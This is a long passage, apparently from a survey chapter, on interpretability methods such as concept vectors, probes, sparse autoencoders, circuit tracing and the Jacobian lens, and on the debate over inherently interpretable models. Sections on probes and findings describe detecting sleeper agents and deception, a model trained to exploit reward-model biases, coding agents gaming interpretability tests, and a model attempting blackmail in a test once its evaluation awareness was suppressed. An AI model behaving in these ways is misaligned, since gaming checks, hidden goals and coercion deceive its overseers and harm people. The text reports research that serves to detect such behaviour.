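According to *Explaining Explainability*, the significance test can miss accidental correlations in the concept pictures, because each run usually has the same concept pictures and only the random ones change. For instance, a vector that Kim and colleagues trained on photographs of CEOs ranked pinstripes as the most CEO-like stripes, probably because of the suits in the photographs. Elisha and colleagues try to reduce such background effects by using only the part of each image that shows the concept.

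The score also counts a sensitivity of 0.1 as much as one of 1.0. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the score unstable for concepts with little influence. In the network whose output is y, the gradient is (0, 1) for every input. The correct vector for c is (1, 0), which gives a sensitivity of zero. Small sampling errors might change the vector to (1, 0.01), which gives a TCAV score of 1, or to (1, −0.01), which gives a score of 0. More examples make the error smaller, but the score still jumps between 0 and 1.

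Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with Φ(S/τ), where τ is the uncertainty in S from the choice of examples and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If τ is 0.2 for all four zebras, their contributions are about 1, 0.69, 1 and 0.01, and the score is 0.67 instead of 0.75. Under the paper's statistical assumptions, each contribution is the probability that the concept raises the class score for that image. Both versions rely on gradients, so saturation can still hide an important concept.

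### Probes as monitors of large models

Companies can also use probes to watch for dangerous behaviour. A monitor only needs the relevant information to be readable, so it can work even if the model never uses that information.

Very simple probes sometimes work very well. Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a *sleeper agent*, a language model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The test used a direction computed from pairs of prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no". These examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the direction detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought that the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have worked. Deception that arises in ordinary training may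 be harder to detect.

Probes also require little extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than either alone, though with wide error bars. Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in publicly available versions of Gemini.

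These probes were more elaborate than a single linear classifier because simpler probes failed on long prompts. A standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If ten harmful tokens score 6 each and all others score 0, the average is 3 in a prompt of 20 tokens but only 0.006 in a prompt of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest score from any token or short stretch of text, but these did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

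A developer may have only a few examples of the behaviour it wants to catch. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positive ones, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so the results may not carry over to new and complex kinds of misbehaviour.

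The main weakness of probes is that they can fail on data unlike their training examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early probes for truth failed even on simple negations. In an extreme case reported in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), two probes were both perfect on held-out examples in which the model followed its instructions, but on the same new trials one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080, far worse than guessing.

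Suppose, for example, that a layer has two activations, (t, e), where t is the true answer to a yes-or-no question and e is the answer the model is about to give. As long as the model is honest, t and e are equal, so probes with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both identify the true answer perfectly. When the model lies, the first probe is still right, but the second is always wrong. Someone using only the second probe might conclude that the model no longer represented the truth.

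Deception may also be too varied for one probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a universal probe improved detection by only 0.032 AUROC. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but they made this choice after seeing the results, so the figure is an upper limit. The instructions used to create the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and train a probe for each.

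Another approach is to restrict what a probe can learn. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, prompted a model to adopt contrasting personas, such as deceptive and honest ones, and found the main directions in which its activations differed. Across ten datasets, probes limited to these directions transferred better than probes trained on the full activations.

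All these methods need someone to name a concept and collect examples of it, which sparse autoencoders don't.

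## Decomposing activations into sparse features and tracing circuits

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from a larger network's activations, without any labelled examples. Researchers developed it in response to the superposition hypothesis. If only a few features are active for any one input, an autoencoder that describes each activation vector with as few directions as possible should be able to recover those features. Researchers can then label the directions and trace how they combine into circuits.

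### How a sparse autoencoder works

The *encoder* turns an activation vector x into a list z of feature activations, most of which are zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds x from z:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity with strength λ. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values in z. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero.

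Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has learned three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct x = (3, 4) exactly as either 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 might compute the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5. It keeps only the 5 and reconstructs x as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). For x = (4, 4), the same procedure gives (3.36, 4.48), with a squared error of 0.64.

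Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

Researchers infer what each feature represents from the inputs that activate it, because the autoencoder doesn't label its features. Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and had it write a short description of the feature. A second language model received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would give 0.5.

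A vague description can pass this test fairly easily. If a feature responds only to contract law, the label "legal language" would still score well, because few random passages contain legal language.

### How researchers find and test circuits

A feature's label describes only when the feature is active, so researchers trace circuits to learn how the network uses it. *Activation patching*, which the previous section applied to a probe's direction, can also locate the components of a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A language model can predict "Sally" using *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. To locate them, a researcher could run the model on a second text with "Polly"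 instead of "Sally", and copy the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second. A head that changes the prediction to "Sally" carries the name.

Ablation tests whether a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, and whether the network can manage without it. In *mean-ablation*, researchers replace a component's activation with its average over many inputs. They then calculate

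faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is an output such as a class score, G is the whole network, C is the circuit with everything else mean-ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component mean-ablated. If the scores are 10 for G, 8 for C and 2 for ∅, the circuit's faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. To measure *completeness*, researchers remove the circuit and apply the same formula to the rest of the network. If the rest scores 3, the result is 1/8, and a low value means that the circuit contains most of what the behaviour needs.

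MLP blocks are difficult to trace because their nonlinear neurons mix many features. A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Researchers can put transcoders in place of the MLP blocks to form a *replacement model*. If they also treat attention and normalisation as fixed for a given input, the influence of one feature on another becomes approximately linear. They can then draw an *attribution graph*, in which the nodes are features and the edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

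A = aₛ × ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

Here aₛ and aₜ are the two features' activations. If aₛ is 2 and raising it by 0.1 raises aₜ by 0.05, the edge has a weight of 2 × (0.05/0.1) = 1. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature can contribute directly to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers still have to test it on the original network.

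### A circuit for a school bus

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, traced circuits in CLIP, an image transformer that learned from captioned pictures. For a photograph of a school bus, their procedure was as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs. They chose 6,144 features with a sparsity of 35, because larger values improved the reconstruction but made the features less monosemantic.
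2. Run the photograph through the network and calculate the edge weights between active features.
3. Add up each feature's edges over all patches of the image, so that the feature becomes a single node.
4. Remove the nodes that contribute little to the prediction, and then the weak edges between the remaining nodes.
5. Interpret each remaining feature by looking at the photographs that activate it most.

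In the resulting graph, early features for colours and textures, such as "blue" and "grid", lead to features for wheels and windows, then to "working vehicle" and finally "school bus". This is much more informative than a heatmap, but "blue" is surprising because school buses are usually yellow. The feature might respond to the sky, or the label might be wrong, and we can't tell which from the graph alone.

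Chen and colleagues tested such graphs on 50 ImageNet classes by mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. Circuits from cross-layer transcoders were consistently more faithful and complete than circuits from sparse autoencoders. They also built a global circuit for each network. Its edge weights depend on the learned weights of the transcoder and on how often two features are active together. For each class, they mean-ablated the ten most important features and measured the network's accuracy:

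| Network | Intact | Random features ablated | Ten most important features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| DINO (trained without labels) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Transformer trained with labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The effect is large for CLIP and modest for DINO. When Chen and colleagues chose CLIP's features by co-activation alone, accuracy fell only to 0.50, so the transcoder's weights added information. These results support the global circuits, but they don't confirm each step in the bus graph.

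Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, used transcoders to study how CLIP and DINO recognise abstract concepts in icons. In their circuits, features for colours and shapes lead to features for concrete objects such as fire, which lead to a concept such as "angry". Icons with written words use a different route. Interventions indicated that the intermediate features matter for the prediction. The labels are less certain because the method labels features only with things that appear in the image. It would label a feature that responds to both red and circles as "red" when no circle was present, hiding the feature's second meaning.

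### Reading activations as words

Lens methods translate a language model's intermediate activations into words. At its last step, a language model multiplies the final residual stream by an *unembedding matrix* U to score every token in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies U to an earlier layer instead. This often fails in early layers, where the same concept may lie along a different direction than in the final layer. The *tuned lens* trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output, but it tends to show the final answer rather than the intermediate steps.

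Anthropic's researchers introduced the *Jacobian lens* in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream h affects the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

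Suppose "spider" lies along (1, 0) in a middle layer and along (0, 1) in the final layer. The logit lens compares these directions directly and gives a score of 0. If J maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), the Jacobian lens gives a score of 1.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

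The *J-space* is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that a few lens directions can describe. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. When they removed the ten strongest lens directions across a broad band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but performance on tasks such as classifying sentiment barely changed. The J-space therefore seems important for some kinds of reasoning, but much of the network's computation happens outside it. The lens is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token.

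Anthropic asked an outside researcher to assess the work. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports a successful replication on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to calculate J. The reviewer found the experiments that changed intermediate steps particularly convincing, and recommends the lens for generating hypotheses but considers it less useful for confirming them. In a test described in a comment below the review, the lens scored 0.746 at detecting when a model had silently followed a hint, while a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

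### Features that depend on the random seed

If an autoencoder finds the features a network uses, training it again from a different random starting point should produce the same features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

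Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features were also active less often, and 38.9% of their automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they covered similar regions of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders often divide the same region in different ways, just as one map might use north and east as its axes while another uses northeast and northwest. If so, the region is a property of the network, but the features used to describe it depend on the autoencoder.

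The figure of 75% doesn't hold for all autoencoders. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability generally rose with more training data when 64 or 128 features were active at a time, but stayed near zero with 256. It also reports that data from a single run predicted which features were stable, with an AUROC of 0.869, so researchers may not have to train many autoencoders to identify unstable features. A modified training method in *Aligned Training* (2026) also improved stability.

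### Random baselines

Stable features could still be wrong, even if they reconstruct the activations well. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a similar type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

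They then compared ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with partly random versions. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, another did the same with the encoder's weights, and a third let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start. The table shows the share of variance explained by JumpReLU autoencoders with 160 active features, and the scores of BatchTopK autoencoders on a causal editing test, in which researchers try to change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

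| Version | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version with limited movement also came close to the fully trained autoencoder in interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. This is a serious problem for the tests, but that version was not really random, because its directions could rotate up to about 37° from where they started (a cosine of 0.8). That leaves considerable room for learning in 2,304 dimensions. The versions with fully random parts did clearly worse on both measures in the table.

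The probing result is harder to dismiss. When researchers predicted a concept from the single best feature, random directions and the fully trained autoencoder both scored 0.70 in one comparison. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They recommend comparing new autoencoders with these baselines.

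### Comparisons with simpler methods

AxBench, a benchmark Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a method can steer a language model towards a concept. A judge model scores each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent response that leaves out the concept scores 0. Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, and that prompting works much better than either.

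Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were partly to blame. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, so a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" received that label. With features chosen this way, sparse autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, but still did worse than prompting. They consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because developers train language models to follow instructions.

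Their result shows that some features are good steering tools. It is weaker evidence that an autoencoder will have a good feature for any concept a user asks for, because they kept only the 50 best matches that passed their filters. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, while Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. The new procedure also needs labelled data, so it loses one of the main advantages of sparse autoencoders.

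Google DeepMind's team found similar results when it probed for known concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) as evidence that autoencoders generalise poorly across tasks.

Another objection is that an autoencoder can score well on a common measure even when what it leaves out makes the network's predictions much worse. Researchers can put the reconstruction x̂ back into the network in place of x and measure how much the predictions suffer. They often report this as the percentage of the loss "recovered", relative to a network with the whole layer set to zero. A comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives a hypothetical example. If the original loss is 2, the loss with the reconstruction is 3, and the loss with the layer set to zero is 13, the autoencoder has recovered 10/11, or 91%. But the rise from 2 to 3 means that the typical probability the model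 gives to the correct next token falls from about 14% to 5%.

When researchers steer with a feature, they can avoid this damage by adding the reconstruction error x − x̂ back to the edited activations. The model then keeps the information that the autoencoder missed, but nobody has explained that information.

### What these methods have found

The best argument for these methods comes from investigations where nobody knew in advance what to look for. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability research and received fabricated reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its answer and described invented progress instead. The Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model processed the results, which suggests that it had recognised them as an attempt to manipulate it. An outside reviewer wrote that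 this explanation would not have come to mind on a first reading of the transcript.

In another case, researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers. On ordinary prompts, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The reviewer called this very impressive because many researchers had taken a while to find the hidden goal. But the reviewer also warned that such artificial training may make a goal unusually easy to detect.

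The researchers also used the lens to test how evaluation awareness affects Sonnet 4.5. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, it wrote in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The reviewer points out that suppressing these words also changes what the model writes, which may affect its later decisions.

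Chen and colleagues applied cross-layer transcoders to image networks and used the global circuits to search automatically for shortcuts, such as relying on an object's usual background. They then intervened on the circuits for individual images, and outperformed existing methods by 11.0% on a dataset designed to test for reliance on such shortcuts.

Anthropic's researchers are also trying to replace single-word readouts with sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary text. According to the review, an automated auditor using the Jacobian lens did about as well as one using these descriptions in some settings, and moderately better than one using sparse autoencoders.

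### How much of a large network they explain

Researchers have so far explained selected behaviours of large networks, but most of the computation remains unexplained, and there is no accepted measure of how much they understand. An autoencoder that explains 85% of the variance in one layer may contain tens of thousands of features that nobody has examined, and it doesn't show how the network uses them. A participant in the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* objected that current work "fails to explain much of the performance of models". Amodei's figures for Claude 3 Sonnet come closest to an estimate, and they imply that researchers had found at most about 3% of its concepts. That figure covers only features, and tracing the circuits that connect them would take much more work.

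## The case for making interpretability a design requirement

Supporters of the second view would rather restrict a network from the start than interpret it afterwards. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made an influential case for doing this in decisions about parole, medicine and credit. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs extended the case to language models.

### Why an imitation must be wrong somewhere

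Rudin's central argument is that a separate, simpler model that explains another model must be wrong for some inputs. If the explanation matched the original completely, it would be the original, and nobody would need both.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of this in which a function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose the shortest program for a network's function is a million bits long, and an explanation is 10,000 bits long. If the explanation matched the network on every input, it would itself be a 10,000-bit program for the network's function, which contradicts the assumption, so the two must differ on at least one input.

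The theorem does not establish whether they differ on one input or on most. It depends on the length of the shortest program, not on the number of weights, so a short description can be exact even for a network that looks complicated, such as the twenty-layer tent network. Rudin's argument also applies only to simple stand-ins for a whole model. A narrower finding, such as that covering a label on an X-ray reverses the diagnosis, can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything else.

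Rudin's practical worry is that users can't tell which of a stand-in's explanations are wrong. If the stand-in agrees with the original model in 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%. Even where the two models agree, they may base their predictions on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only information correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

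A simple rule can match most of a model's predictions without describing how the model works. Suppose a model predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three past offences, which applies to 45 of the 50 people in group A and 5 of the 50 in group B. The rule "predict an arrest only for people in group A" agrees with the model for 90 of the 100 people, 45 in each group, even though the model never uses the group. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which discusses Rudin's argument, calls such a rule a "how-possibly explanation" because it describes one way the model might work.

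### Contesting decisions and finding mistakes

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If 1% of entries had typing errors, about 73% of forms would contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin cites reports of wrongful parole denials and bail decisions that resulted from such errors. Defendants can't show that a mistake changed their score unless they can see how COMPAS combines the entries.

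Rudin contrasts this with a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from Florida court data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. If a clerk enters four prior offences instead of three for a 40-year-old, the prediction changes from "no arrest" to "arrest", and the defendant can point to the entry responsible. A judge can also see what the rules leave out, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

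However, COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it, so the case is better evidence for requiring disclosure than for requiring a particular kind of model. Disclosure would not be enough for a deep network, because a defendant could do nothing with a list of a billion weights.

The other practical argument is that people can debug a model they can read. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. By interpreting the results, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting them improved the predictions. In another case, researchers discovered that a network for reading X-rays was picking up on the word "portable", which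 indicated the type of X-ray machine. Rudin thinks an interpretable model would have exposed this, but concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have too. However, an engineer with a separate explanation has two models to troubleshoot. If a heatmap looks wrong, the fault may lie in the network or in the heatmap.

### Five conditions for a valid explanation

Rudin mainly criticized imitation models. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs extend the criticism to methods that study a network's own activations. Standard training rewards correct predictions, but not sensible responses to missing inputs or representations that split into meaningful parts. On their account, post-hoc methods look for a structure that training did not reward.

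They call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A method that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantities in the explanation are part of the computation behind the output | A sparse autoencoder whose features exist only in a second network |
| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing those quantities | The gradient of a saturated network, which is zero even if removing the input would change the output |
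| Validity | Training has prepared the network for such changes | Occlusion with a grey square, if the network never saw one in training |
| Interpretation | The description of each quantity is accurate | A concept bottleneck whose "sports" concept also carries information about gender |
| Coverage | The explained quantities account for a stated minimum share of the output | A concept bottleneck that most of the prediction bypasses |

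For concepts, the explanation is a sum. If φ_c is the contribution of concept c to the score of a possible next word, and ρ is the part that no concept explains, the score is

ℓ = Σ φ_c + ρ

Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 4.5, of which "sports" contributes 3, "competition" contributes 1 and ρ is 0.5. The explanation predicts that removing "sports" will lower the score by 3. Agreement requires the actual drop to be within a chosen tolerance of 3. The two concepts contribute 4 of the 4.5, so coverage is 89%. If they contributed only 0.3 and 0.1, and ρ were 4.1, the terms would still add up to exactly 4.5, but coverage would be only 9%.

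Madsen and colleagues' definition guarantees answers to specified questions, such as which concepts contributed to a word, and someone has to choose the tolerance and the minimum coverage. They don't claim that the whole model becomes transparent. In Steerling-8B, the language model they built this way, the concept layer contains 4% of the parameters. The sum of the concepts' contributions doesn't explain how the rest of the network recognised that a text was about sports.

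Their diagnosis also needs qualifying, because training may create structure that nobody specified, as BERT's reliance on parts of speech shows. Madsen and colleagues accept that any of the post-hoc methods can succeed, but object that none is guaranteed to. Researchers can still test whether an explanation agrees with an ordinary network by intervening on the network, but they have to repeat the test for each new explanation.

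### Equally accurate networks, contradictory explanations

A faithful explanation may also depend on which network training happened to produce. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, call this *explanatory multiplicity*. Suppose two measures of an applicant's finances, a and b, are always equal in a bank's training data. One model computes the credit score as 2a − b and another as 2b − a. For an applicant with a = b = 1, both models return 1, but a contributes +2 in the first and −1 in the second. Each explanation is true of its own model. If the applicant follows the first explanation and raises a to 2, the first model's score rises to 3 and the second's falls to 0, so the advice would lower the applicant's score if the bank had switched to the second model. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports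 that advice of this kind often fails to transfer between equally good models.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained sets of 100 networks that differed only in random choices, such as the initial weights or the order of the training data. For pairs of similarly accurate networks that gave the same answer for the same input, they measured what fraction of the most important input features the two networks shared. If each network's heatmap marks ten features and six appear in both, the overlap is 0.6.

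On tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally had less overlap than networks that differed only in the order of their training data. On images, the source of randomness made less difference. For up to about half the test images in one collection of photographs, at least two of the similarly accurate networks also chose different labels. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap doesn't prove the networks work differently inside, since attribution methods can give different results even for a single network.

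Madsen and colleagues respond by fixing the list of concepts, the representation of a missing input and the additive form before training. Every training run then produces explanations in the same terms, which makes them easier to compare but doesn't make them agree. The two credit models above are completely transparent and use the same two inputs, yet they contradict each other. Explanatory multiplicity is therefore a problem for both views.

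Rudin sees having a choice among equally good models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one they find most interpretable, and argues that an interpretable one often exists. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) instead recommends averaging several models to get more reliable explanations. The average of the two credit models is 0.5a + 0.5b, which removes the contradiction. The bank would then have to base its decisions on the average too, or the explanation would describe a model it doesn't use.

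### Useful explanations that are partly wrong

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) answers Rudin and other critics by pointing out that scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than those who saw only the AI's prediction, and were better at telling when to overrule the AI. The paper also cites studies that found explanations made people rely too heavily on the AI, or made their joint performance worse.

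Explanations can also convey much of what a model has learned. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations back into predictors. On its datasets, the predictor built from SHAP did almost as well as an interpretable model trained directly on the task. The paper acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation might do well for the wrong reasons, and that its measure does not assess whether people can contest a decision.

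Rudin's defenders can accept all this and reply that an explanation's usefulness depends on its purpose. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows when friction matters, but the user of an explanation that is right 90% of the time doesn't know when it fails. That may be acceptable to a hospital that wants better diagnoses on average, but much less so to a prisoner appealing against one decision, because the explanation of that decision may be wrong.

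### Readable parts, large models and different audiences

A model made of readable parts can still be too large to understand, like Lipton's decision tree with thousands of branches. Rudin replies that each decision may have a short explanation even if the whole model takes pages to write down. Suppose a bank denies a loan whenever an applicant meets any of several hundred conditions, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". An applicant who meets this condition needs to see only that condition, which is an exact and sufficient reason for the denial.

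This works less well for approvals. An applicant gets a loan only by meeting none of the conditions, so a full explanation has to list them all. A regulator checking whether the rules are fair overall would also have to study every one. Explanations of Steerling-8B can also be long, even for a single prediction, because it uses 32 of the more than 33,000 concepts in its library and 128 others at a time.

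Readability also depends on the reader. Madsen and colleagues want a library to cover fine-grained concepts such as "gradient clipping for recurrent networks", which most loan applicants would not understand, though an engineer would. Rudin agrees that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, but notes that accuracy also has many measures, and researchers choose one to suit the problem. A developer can likewise choose an audience and a question, then test whether that audience can answer it. This takes expertise in the subject as well as in machine learning, which makes interpretable models more expensive to build.

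### Training on a measure of interpretability

The objection that applies most directly to neural networks is a case of Goodhart's law, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a network trained to match its concepts to their labels could have a "sports" activation of 0.9 for texts about men's sports and 0.8 for texts about women's sports. Both values are close to the target of 1, so the concept appears to match its label, but the rest of the network can use the difference as a hidden signal for gender.

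*Agentic-imodels* (2026) provides some evidence on how often this happens. AI coding agents repeatedly redesigned prediction models to improve their performance and their scores on a set of interpretability tests. Some of the models scored much lower on tests the agents hadn't used, and manual inspection showed that these models often exploited the original tests. With the suspicious models excluded, scores on the original and new tests had a correlation of 0.65. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have been real, although excluding those models makes the correlation look better.

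The danger doesn't apply equally to all five conditions. If the output is a sum of concept contributions, nativeness and agreement follow from the arithmetic, whatever the network learns. Interpretation and coverage depend on training, so a network can learn to inflate those scores. Madsen and colleagues add penalties for hidden information and for predictions that bypass the concepts, but one measure can still worsen as another improves. When they trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions, the concepts' share of the output rose from 0.876 to 0.893, and the concepts matched their descriptions slightly better. But the measure of overlap between the predefined concepts and the others, which should be low, rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

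Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of training, as supporters of post-hoc interpretation already recommend for their tools. An auditor can also use probes or sparse autoencoders on an inherently interpretable model to look for information that its concept labels don't cover.

### Everywhere, or only for high-stakes decisions

Rudin's claim covers only high-stakes decisions and models that people need to troubleshoot. Even for high-stakes decisions, Rudin's suggested rule would exclude a black box only if an equally good interpretable model existed, and Rudin warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful systems.

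*The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* goes further and calls for a general shift to intrinsically interpretable neural networks, because post-hoc methods systematically disagree in their explanations of the same model outputs. That disagreement is a good reason not to rely on a single post-hoc method, but it doesn't show that every network needs an explanation. The arguments about parole and credit depend on someone having a decision to contest, and users of a program that sorts holiday photographs have little to contest. Madsen and colleagues argue that developers can train and scale interpretability like any other capability, which would make a universal requirement more practical without making it necessary.

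The limited claim is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The same language model can suggest a recipe or assess a loan application, and its developer may not know in advance which it will do. A requirement on high-stakes uses would stop a bank from using an opaque model for loans but leave the developer free to build one. Extending the requirement to any model that someone might use for such decisions would cover nearly every large language model and come close to requiring interpretability everywhere.

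## How networks are built to be interpretable

Most interpretable designs keep an ordinary deep network and constrain only the last few steps before the output, though a few constrain every layer. Ji and colleagues group the designs by their built-in explanation, which may be a score for each input feature, a transparent function, a set of named concepts, a comparison with typical examples or a logical rule.

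### Prototype networks

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It learns from labels for whole images, so nobody has to mark the parts.

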